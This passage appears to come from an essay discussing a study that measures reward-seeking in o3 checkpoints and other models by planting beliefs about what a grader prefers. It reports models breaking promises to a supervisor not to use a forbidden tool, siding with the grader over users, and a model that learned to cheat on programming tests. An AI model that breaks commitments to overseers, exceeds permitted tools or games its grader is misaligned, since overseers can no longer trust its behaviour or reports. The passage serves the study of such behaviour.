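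Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell such procedures apart. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

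The researchers had two reasons for this design. When they stated a grader's preference in the prompt, models sometimes recognized the test and did what they thought would look good. In early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model might follow the grader's preference to please its users. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removes that explanation.

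Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to complete a programming task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The later version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty.

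Another experiment suggests that the late version was not merely better at absorbing the documents. The researchers gave models opposite beliefs about which trivial features of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, different parties preferred. As training progressed, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of these other parties.

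The method also gave the expected result for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests during another group's training. On one feature of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

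Højmark and colleagues show that training on an external score can make a model's behaviour depend more on its estimate of what the scorer will reward. They caution that the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also measured what models did, not whether they answered factual questions truthfully. The study therefore does not establish that training on an answer key makes a model aim to match the key instead of the facts.

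This is a serious problem for the plan of installing reliable processes and leaving the agent to run them. A designer who finds that a model answers 95% of graded questions correctly knows the reliability of one process type, answering questions when a grader has the answers. If the model is giving the answers it expects the grader to accept, that figure may not apply to questions nobody will grade, which include most of the questions people would want its help with.

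A similar experiment could test this directly. Researchers could take questions that a model already answers correctly and teach one copy that the grader's answer key is correct and another that it contains particular wrong answers. The second copy's documents would have to state plainly that the key was mistaken, or that copy might treat the key as evidence about the facts. A model that aimed at the truth would give the same answers in both cases.
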